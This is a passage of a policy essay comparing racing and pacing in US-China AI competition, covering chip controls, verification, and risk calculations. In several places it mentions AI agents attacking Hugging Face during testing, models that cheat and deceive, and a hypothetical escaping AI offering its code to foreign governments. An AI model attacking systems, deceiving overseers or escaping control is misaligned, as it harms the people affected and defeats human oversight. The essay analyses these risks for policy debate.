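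Washington's repeated loosening of the controls may be worse than either course. Each sale gives China computing power now, but Chinese planners have learned that America may stop selling at any time, so they will keep trying to replace American chips. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers first turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, and that Beijing then approved some purchases by large internet companies. China appears to be buying what it needs for now while protecting its own industry.

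### Locks on nuclear weapons

These cases are well known partly because they went badly or caused controversy, so they don't show how often security measures leave hazards behind. Some measures make the world safer. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft that were ready to take off, with very few American guards to stop anyone from using them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered that American nuclear weapons in Europe be fitted with permissive action links, locks that prevented anyone from arming a weapon without a code.

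Kennedy's immediate worry was that an ally or a rogue officer might use an American nuclear weapon. The locks became more valuable with time. When Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, and the locks made it much less likely that either could use one it had seized. Later versions disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes.

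The United States shared information about its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union because it wanted other countries to copy the idea. A Soviet lock reduced the risk of an unauthorised attack on America without helping the Soviet Union win a war. The result would have been much the same if spies had stolen the idea.

Even these locks had limits. The navy left them off its submarine missiles for decades because it worried that a submarine might be unable to receive the code in a war. The locks also made forward deployment safer, which may have made it easier for the United States to keep about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1970s. They would not have stopped a president who had decided to start a war, but they removed one cause of catastrophe and had few drawbacks.

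### Questions for a new measure

Once rivals copy a security measure, everyone has it, which is good if the measure is a lock but bad if it is a first-strike weapon. How long the advantage lasts therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose a new weapon cuts the yearly risk of war by half a percentage point for four years, until the rival copies it, and then keeps the risk a tenth of a point above its original level for the next 40. A government that looked only at the first four years would call the weapon a success, but over the full 44 years it would add about four points of risk and remove only about two.

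Leakage differs from imitation because it can give a dangerous technology to people who could never have made it. Rivals needed large missile industries to copy MIRVs, whereas hackers only had to download EternalBlue to use it. A stolen AI model would be closer to EternalBlue.

A measure becomes locked in when ending it would be more dangerous or costly than keeping it, or when nobody can check whether others have ended it too. Organised interests make this more likely, though they do not always start the process. Green and Long describe how parts of the US Air Force at first resisted putting multiple warheads on each missile, because doing so weakened the case for buying more missiles. Civilians in the Pentagon overcame this resistance partly by agreeing to pay for a larger warhead. By 1979 the armed forces were defending multiple-warhead missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed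 that year's arms control treaty only after President Carter had approved the MX, a missile with ten warheads. AI companies, chipmakers and military contractors will likewise have a stake in whatever policy makes them money, including policies they once opposed.

Anyone proposing a new security measure should be able to answer six questions:

1. Would we still want it after our rivals had copied it?
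2. What could a thief do with it?
3. Is there a point after which nobody could verify a ban, and how soon will we reach it?
4. What would make us stop, and who has the power to stop it?
5. Who profits if it continues, and do they also supply the estimates of the threat?
6. Who will bear the harm if it goes wrong, and have they had any say?

A bad answer doesn't have to rule out a measure, since a country facing an immediate attack may have to accept a later hazard. But some hazards are easy to reduce in advance. The NSA could have prepared for the theft of its tools by arranging to warn Microsoft sooner, and Nixon could have delayed tests for a few months to find out whether Moscow would accept a ban. The third question is the most urgent for AI, because governments can still count large data centres but may find it much harder to track trained models once they spread.

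## Alternatives to racing and what they cost

A government that decides not to race still has to do something about AI, so racing is justified only if it is better than the best alternative. A country can slow down while staying in front, show that it could win but hold back from using what it has built, negotiate limits with its rivals, or work on safety and defence alone. It can also combine these, or threaten sabotage under MAIM, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Each option gives up some of the country's lead or security.

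### Pacing from in front

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

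Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

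He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how the company trains its models as well as test the finished ones. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Governments would need to help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance.

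The plan depends on outside evaluators. In a trust dilemma, a company will slow down only if it expects its competitors to do the same, and evaluators who can see each company's training runs can tell the others whether it is slowing down. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would also have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before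 using a new model to help build a more advanced one.

Suppose that building a model takes six months and that each new model halves the time needed to build the next. Five generations would then take less than twelve months. If work stopped for 14 days after each of the first four, they would take 13½ months. They would take about 19½ months with a 60-day wait and about 23½ with a 90-day wait. The delay matters more as progress speeds up, because no developer could build more than four generations a year with a 90-day wait, however fast its AI worked. In practice, developers would keep using older models during the wait, so it would add less time than this. The wait also doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last.

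Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, which would allow 26 generations a year. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff into security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a developer can use extra time well, although fixing security issues is not the same as learning to control a much more capable AI. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, but the companies best placed to benefit from Anthropic's delay are American.

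### Critics of pacing

Some critics think the plan is far too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports independent audits of risk reports but worries that a company could satisfy the auditors without becoming any safer. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and another that it actually follows. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that Anthropic cannot build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out in time.

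Others object to who is in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of the company he thinks is winning. The second essay partly addresses this objection by proposing laws that would bind every developer. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, goes further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. An American ban would remove the danger from American companies, but its effect on the world would depend on whether China followed.

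People who fear losing to China think even modest pacing is reckless. David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts the need for guardrails but calls losing the American edge a threat to national security, Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that speed, security and safety become a single strategy once AI starts building AI. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control is highest at that point.

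Amodei shares some of this fear. Bauschard quotes his view that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and reports that he wants democracies to slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. But a lead of six or seven months is too short to allow the extra year or two he hopes for, so either China must slow down as well or the lead must grow. Amodei wants to tighten controls on chips and stop China from copying American models, which he thinks would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

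Chinese commentators mostly attack this part of the plan. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, sees a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on pacing while trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that companies have an incentive to make AI sound dangerous because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure.

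Xiang's criticism is serious, even though state media have their own reasons to oppose chip controls. China has little reason to join a slowdown designed to leave it further behind. An American government could offer to relax some controls in return for inspected limits, if it preferred those limits to a wider lead.

The official English-language *China Daily* was also hostile, but it wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese standards officials have themselves warned that AI may go beyond human control.

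### What a slowdown would do to China

In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to work out what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Its estimate that China is six to seven months behind is based mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by public release date. ChinaTalk's writer adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

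The estimate that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without American help builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past progress, it estimated that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated, using evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation, that China recovers about half of that lead by copying American models.

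The earlier formula for a lead, log R / log g, gives two years for a sixteenfold advantage if computing power grows fourfold a year. Better methods also get more out of each chip. If they triple what a chip can do every year, effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, and the formula gives 13.4 months, close to the institute's figure.

ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only one of the ways Chinese developers benefit from following the leaders, much as cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. The developers can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, use techniques that others have already shown to work, and hear about new ideas from spies or at parties. ChinaTalk doesn't think China makes up for its shortage of chips by finding cleverer methods, since companies with more chips can run more experiments.

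ChinaTalk then considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what American developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each improvement in capability needs several times more computing power than the one before. With effective computing power growing twelvefold a year, the formula implies that giving up half of it would shorten the lead by only about 3.3 months. Giving up three-quarters would shorten it by 6.7 months, eliminating it unless China also slowed down because it had less to copy.

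In the other scenario, companies develop AI as fast as before but hold each new model back for longer to test it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese company matches it in July. If the American company waits until July to release it, the Chinese company may not match it until the following January. The public sees the same six-month gap, but the American company is really a year ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers could match the model unaided after thirteen or fourteen months, so delays of more than about seven months would bring little extra benefit.

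Holding back releases is therefore a cheap way to protect a lead, but it does not slow how fast capabilities grow inside the company. Developers could still use the unreleased model to build its successor, and keeping a model from the public gives a few people exclusive access that makes a coup easier. ChinaTalk points out that governments could combine the two approaches. American companies would lose some revenue either way, though it would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

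Both scenarios depend on how much China can still copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, an American slowdown will do less to slow China, but the United States will have a lead closer to 13 months and can use more of it to slow down.

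Protections against copying AI models may not last. Resellers in China sell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in software writing, where customers can see every step the model takes. This skill also matters most for building better AI.

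China shows early signs of slowing. Z.AI's next flagship model is behind schedule, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of large foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses all such access, a person familiar with the company expects its major releases to come more than a year apart instead of six months, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The analyst Kyle Chan told VOA that blocking distillation mostly delays updates to existing models, while restricting computing power delays the next generation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could widen to as much as nine months.

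Much of this comes from anonymous sources. Chinese companies are also adapting, and Z.AI has already released a smaller model that it says performs as well as one several times its size. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. By the formula, losing the rented computing power would set China back about six weeks, and losing both would set it back about three months. Companies that depend on foreign data centres, such as Moonshot, would suffer much more than these averages suggest.

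Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. He puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. The formula gives a lead of about 10½ months for a ninefold advantage, but if four American companies each had a quarter of the American total, each would be less than four months ahead of a single Chinese project. An American government that wants to pace may therefore need the power to make its own companies work together, which would also concentrate control over AI.

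### Showing the ability to win

Gentzel's idea is to deter rivals from racing by showing that one could win. A state could build the systems that would most destabilise relations with its rivals but deploy them only if the rivals raced anyway.

Something like this worked for missile defence. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly allowed the Nixon administration to go ahead with the Safeguard system, which it defended partly as something to bargain with. Three years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting such defences, and in 1976 the United States closed its only Safeguard site after a few months of full operation. But the Soviet Union already had its own system around Moscow, so both sides had something to give up. Missile defence also needed enormous radars that took years to build, so each side would have had plenty of warning if the other had changed its mind.

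A withheld AI gives much less warning, because its owner can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers in hours. A rival deciding whether to attack will therefore consider what the system could do to it next month, even if the owner has not used the system yet. A stronger demonstration of the AI makes the rival's chance to act seem closer to running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

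Withholding a system also removes only part of the danger. The state has to build the dangerous AI before it can show it to anyone, so it still risks losing control of it or having it stolen. For example, OpenAI was only testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not deployed them.

A safer alternative to racing would be to show the capacity to build superintelligence without building it. The United States could keep its large advantage in chips, researchers and electricity while agreeing not to use them for superintelligence. A rival would then have months of warning before an American system was ready, and the United States would be in a strong position if the rival broke its word. This only deters a rival that can see the chips and believes they will stay under American control.

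### What inspectors could check

Arms control has worked best when treaties limited things that were large, few and slow to build. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers stopped most construction of battleships, which nobody could build in secret. They then competed in cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936. The Soviet Union broke its missile defence treaty with the United States by building a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites detected the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

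Inspectors can see things that satellites miss. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But inspectors need to know where to look. The international inspectors who visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium.

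AI has some features that would help inspectors. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could keep a register of who owns them. Mint reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. This should make smuggling harder, and inspectors enforcing an agreement could use a similar system to check that chips had not been moved to a secret site.

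It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Embedded evaluators could find out, but China would have to admit foreigners, or people foreigners trust, to its most sensitive laboratories. Nobody can count ideas for better algorithms, or be sure that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement only need to catch serious violations before the cheat can gain much from them. Suppose a banned model would take three months to train on all of a leading developer's computing power, and a cheat has hidden a twentieth of that amount. Training would take the cheat five years. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the site each year, they have an 83% chance of finding it before training is finished.

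Better algorithms make cheating harder to catch. If they cut the computing power needed to a third every year, the cheater can wait about 18 months, train for 11, and finish in about two and a half years. The inspectors' chance of finding the site in time falls to 58%. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too.

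A 58% chance of detection may be good enough for a government that could survive being cheated. A government that thinks a few months' lead is decisive will want far better odds. It could get them by limiting the total number of chips as well as their use, since a cheater would then have fewer chips to hide.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention that would postpone some of these decisions. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold in AI's ability to improve itself, and when AI crossed it, they would briefly halt frontier development while delegates drafted treaties. Governments can agree to this more easily now, because they don't yet know who will be ahead, and the proposal needs only a short halt at first. But whoever was ahead might deny that the threshold had been crossed, and delegates would have little time to settle questions that took decades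 in nuclear arms control. Much of the verification work would have to be done beforehand.

A slowdown lasting years would be a larger undertaking. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes one. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, used "Plan A" for a strong international agreement that might provide about ten years for safety work. He expected one to three years if the American government alone made this a priority, and months if the leading company alone did. By his estimates, an agreement could give far more time than pacing alone, but it also needs the most political will, and a bad agreement could leave the countries that honor it behind.

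### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started with much smaller steps. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the latter the China-US AI dialogue. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent added a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his second essay.

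Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A similar channel between Washington and Beijing could help with AI incidents. If stray American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it would first have to know this itself, and Chinese officials would have to believe it. The channel would be more useful if companies had to report such incidents to their government within hours.

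Governments give up very little by holding talks like these, although they would have to leave out tests that could teach someone how to make a weapon. The talks also do little to slow a race, since nothing announced so far limits what either country may build. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country complies. The habit of talking may still help later, as early contacts between scientists helped nuclear arms control.

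Chip controls complicate the talks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and says a middle path is more likely. Relaxing the controls in exchange for ordinary trade concessions would give up part of the U.S. lead without making AI any safer. If the United States is going to trade the controls away, it would do better to get inspections in return.

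### Safety and defence without an agreement

Some measures make sense whatever China does. Astral Codex Ten lists several that cost very little compared with training a model. Companies would publish a safety policy, protect employees who report violations of it, test whether their AI can help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it can. By the formula, a company that spent 1% of its computing power on safety tests would fall behind by about a day and a half, and one that spent 10% would fall behind by about two weeks. The serious setbacks come when a test finds a problem and the company has to stop and fix it.

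Better security protects the public from AI misuse and a country's or company's lead from theft, so advocates of racing should want it too. But it slows researchers down and can keep out evaluators and journalists who might notice abuse.

Sharing safety research gives up some secrecy but lowers the risk that somebody else will lose control of AI. Governments should be most willing to share research that does not make AI more capable, such as ways to detect deception or shut down a runaway agent. But the model by Stafford and colleagues shows that a partial improvement in safety can tempt developers to use riskier systems. Developers could reduce that danger by publishing a method's known failures along with the method.

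Defensive technology could make a short lead in AI useful even after rivals catch up. 80,000 Hours expects any worrying ability of the best American models to appear in Chinese ones about six months later, which would give defenders that long to prepare. If they can repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months, only an eighth will still be vulnerable after six months, compared with half after two. Governments could use the same time to stockpile protective masks or to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to make a virus.

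Some defences can do harm. Missile shields can help an attacker, and an AI that finds flaws for people to repair also finds them for anyone who wants to exploit them. Masks and vaccines alarm nobody, but they would offer little protection from a superintelligence that could invent new kinds of attack faster than people could respond. A country that relied on defence would therefore still need some way to stop anyone from building a superintelligence too soon.

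## A worked comparison of racing and pacing

Racing lowers some risks and raises others, so judging it requires comparing its total risk with that of the alternative considered here, pacing. The inputs below are invented to show how the premises fit together and are not estimates of the real risks.

### The calculation

The world avoids catastrophe only if there is no catastrophic war, humans keep control of AI, and the winner does not misuse its power in a lasting way. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

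(1 − war) × (1 − loss of control) × (1 − lasting misuse)

Suppose lasting misuse is 5% likely if one's own side wins and 25% likely if the rival does. Racing gives one's own side an 80% chance of winning, with a 3% risk of war and a 15% risk of losing control. Pacing gives it a 65% chance of winning, with a 2% risk of war and an 8% risk of losing control.

| | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of lasting misuse | 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9% | 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 25% = 12% |
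| Chance of no war | 97% | 98% |
| Chance of keeping control | 85% | 92% |
| Chance of no lasting misuse | 91% | 88% |
| Chance of avoiding all three | 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.91 = 75.0% | 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.88 = 79.3% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **25.0%** | **20.7%** |

Racing cuts the risk of lasting misuse by three percentage points, because the rival is less likely to win. But it adds one point to the risk of war and seven to the risk of losing control, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 4.3 points lower with pacing. With these inputs, racing would be the worse choice even if it guaranteed victory, because the risk of catastrophe would still be 21.7%.

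### What would reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Value used | Racing is safer if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control when racing | 15% | below 10.1% |
| Loss of control when pacing | 8% | above 13.0% |
| Lasting misuse if the rival wins | 25% | above 54% |
| Own side's chance of winning when pacing | 65% | below 41% |
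| War when pacing | 2% | above 7.3% |

The result is most sensitive to the risk of losing control. If a race added only two percentage points to that risk instead of seven, racing would come out ahead in this comparison. Evidence that the rival is wicked would strengthen the case for racing much less, because racing lowers the rival's chance of victory by only 15 points. A rival's victory would have to bring lasting catastrophe more than half the time for that reduction to outweigh the added dangers.

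Two smaller changes can together reverse the result, though neither would be enough alone. If racing carries a 12% risk of losing control and a rival's victory leads to lasting misuse 40% of the time, racing has a total risk of 24.9% and pacing 25.4%.

### If the rival is careless

The calculation so far is biased toward pacing because it assumes that a winning rival's AI would be as safe as one's own. Advocates of racing can repeat their best objection, that the rival may be careless.

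We can allow for this by setting the risk of losing control at 25% whenever the rival wins, whatever one's own side does. The chance of avoiding both loss of control and misuse then depends on who wins.

| | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| If one's own side wins | 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75% | 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% |
| If the rival wins | 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% |
| Average, weighted by who wins | 0.80 × 80.75% + 0.20 × 56.25% = 75.85% | 0.65 × 87.4% + 0.35 × 56.25% = 76.5% |
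| After allowing for war | 0.97 × 75.85% = 73.6% | 0.98 × 76.5% = 75.0% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **26.4%** | **25.0%** |

The gap narrows from 4.3 points to 1.4, which is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the inputs. Racing is now safer if its own risk of losing control is below about 13%, or if a victorious rival's risk is above about 37%. Pacing also needs at least a 60% chance of winning to be safer, up from 41%. The objection does not reverse the result, but a modest error in any of several inputs now could.

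### Published estimates of AI catastrophe

AI researchers have given figures for something close to the total risk from AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 researchers to a 2023 survey. It asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. He warns that they probably echo published polls, so they add little evidence.)

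In the next round of the survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. Only 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

Given these figures, a 15% risk of losing control does not look unusual. Roussel and colleagues chose the same number for their model, partly because 38% to 51% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster. But the surveys did not ask about a race, so each respondent had to guess how fast and how carefully people would build AI. Their answers also cover misuse as well as loss of control.

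Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. Amodei's 10% to 25%, for example, is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him. More than 270 experts also arrived at 10%, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. But their estimate is for an event that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years, which humanity could recover from.

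Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to such predictions altogether. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past extinctions, so the surveys measure what researchers believe, not whether they are right.

The spread of opinion is still useful for testing the comparison. If both sides are equally careful, as in the first calculation, how far would pacing have to cut the risk of losing control to be the safer choice?

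| Loss of control when racing | Pacing must bring it below | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not possible | – |
| 5% (the 2023 median) | 2.8% | 45% |
| 10% (the 2024 median) | 7.9% | 21% |
| 18% (the 2024 mean) | 16.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 2% |

Someone who puts the risk at 18% should prefer pacing if it removes at least a ninth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 5% should prefer pacing only if it removes almost half. Below about 2.3%, racing is safer even if pacing eliminates the risk. This seems to favour racing for a sceptic like LeCun, although a person who thinks AI is too weak to escape human control may also doubt that it could give anyone lasting power over the world, and would then have to lower the 25% for a rival's misuse too.

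Few of these estimates address what matters most, which is how much difference pacing makes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) does. It puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under a strong international agreement that buys about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort. By that standard, 8% is very optimistic for pacing, since Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two, but 15% may be just as optimistic for a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, is more pessimistic about the best case. Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and that its authors think the chance of anything like it happening is only 5% to 20%.

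The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which national security professionals considered the trade-off more directly. Of the respondents, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths, at or above the level at which they would question pushing for American leadership in AI. 40% saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, supported the survey, which closed before the attack on Hugging Face.

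### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the three chances assumes the dangers are independent, but one can easily lead to another. Rendall and colleagues repeat researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaping AI could send its source code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. Losing control of an AI might then also start a war.

How often the three dangers occur together affects the total risk more than it affects the ranking of racing and pacing. If they never occurred together, the risk of catastrophe would be 27% with racing and 22% with pacing. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 15% with racing and 12% with pacing. Racing would be safer only if its dangers overlapped much more than those of pacing.

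The calculation also counts every catastrophe as equally bad. Most wars, even nuclear ones, would not be existential catastrophes, so someone concerned only with existential risk should give war much less weight. Leaving war out entirely reduces the advantage of pacing from 4.3 points to 3.6.

Lasting misuse is harder to weigh. If it is half as bad as losing control of AI, the advantage of pacing grows to about six points, because misuse is the one danger that racing reduces. Racing is safer only if lasting misuse is at least 2.3 times as bad as losing control. Few people would say that of every kind of misuse, though some might say it of a regime that tortured its subjects for centuries.

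*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about a similar simplification. Its model treats disempowerment by a rival state as no better than nuclear war or an AI takeover, although states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. Correcting this could make racing more attractive in that model, because a state that races may still lose, and losing would then count as less bad. In the calculation above, the same correction favours pacing, because the side that paces is more likely to lose.

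The calculation also covers only a single contest. In reality the loser might keep going, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge about their own model. Suppose winning a race would end the danger for good, but pacing left some chance of a second contest as dangerous as the first. Racing would then be safer if that chance were above about 26%. This is Gentzel's case for racing early, and it depends on the victory lasting. If a second contest is equally likely after either policy, pacing is still safer.

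Delay prolongs any other dangers that a safe superintelligence would remove. If this background risk were 1% a year, pacing would lose its advantage once it took about five and a half years longer than racing.

Finally, the inputs leave out how the rival responds, which could easily change which option is safer in the version with a careless rival. If pacing persuaded the rival to take more care, so that its risk of losing control fell from 25% to 15%, the total risk under pacing would drop to 22.5%, compared with 26.4% for racing. If the rival instead used the slowdown to catch up, and one's own chance of winning fell from 65% to 55%, the total risk under pacing would be 28.1%, and racing would be safer.

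A government can revisit its choice between racing and pacing. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a game with many rounds, a country would hold back until it had more to gain from getting ahead of its opponent than from further safety work. It could therefore begin by pacing, watch what the rival did, and speed up if its chance of winning came close to 60%. This only helps if the country can see the rival gaining while there is still time to respond.
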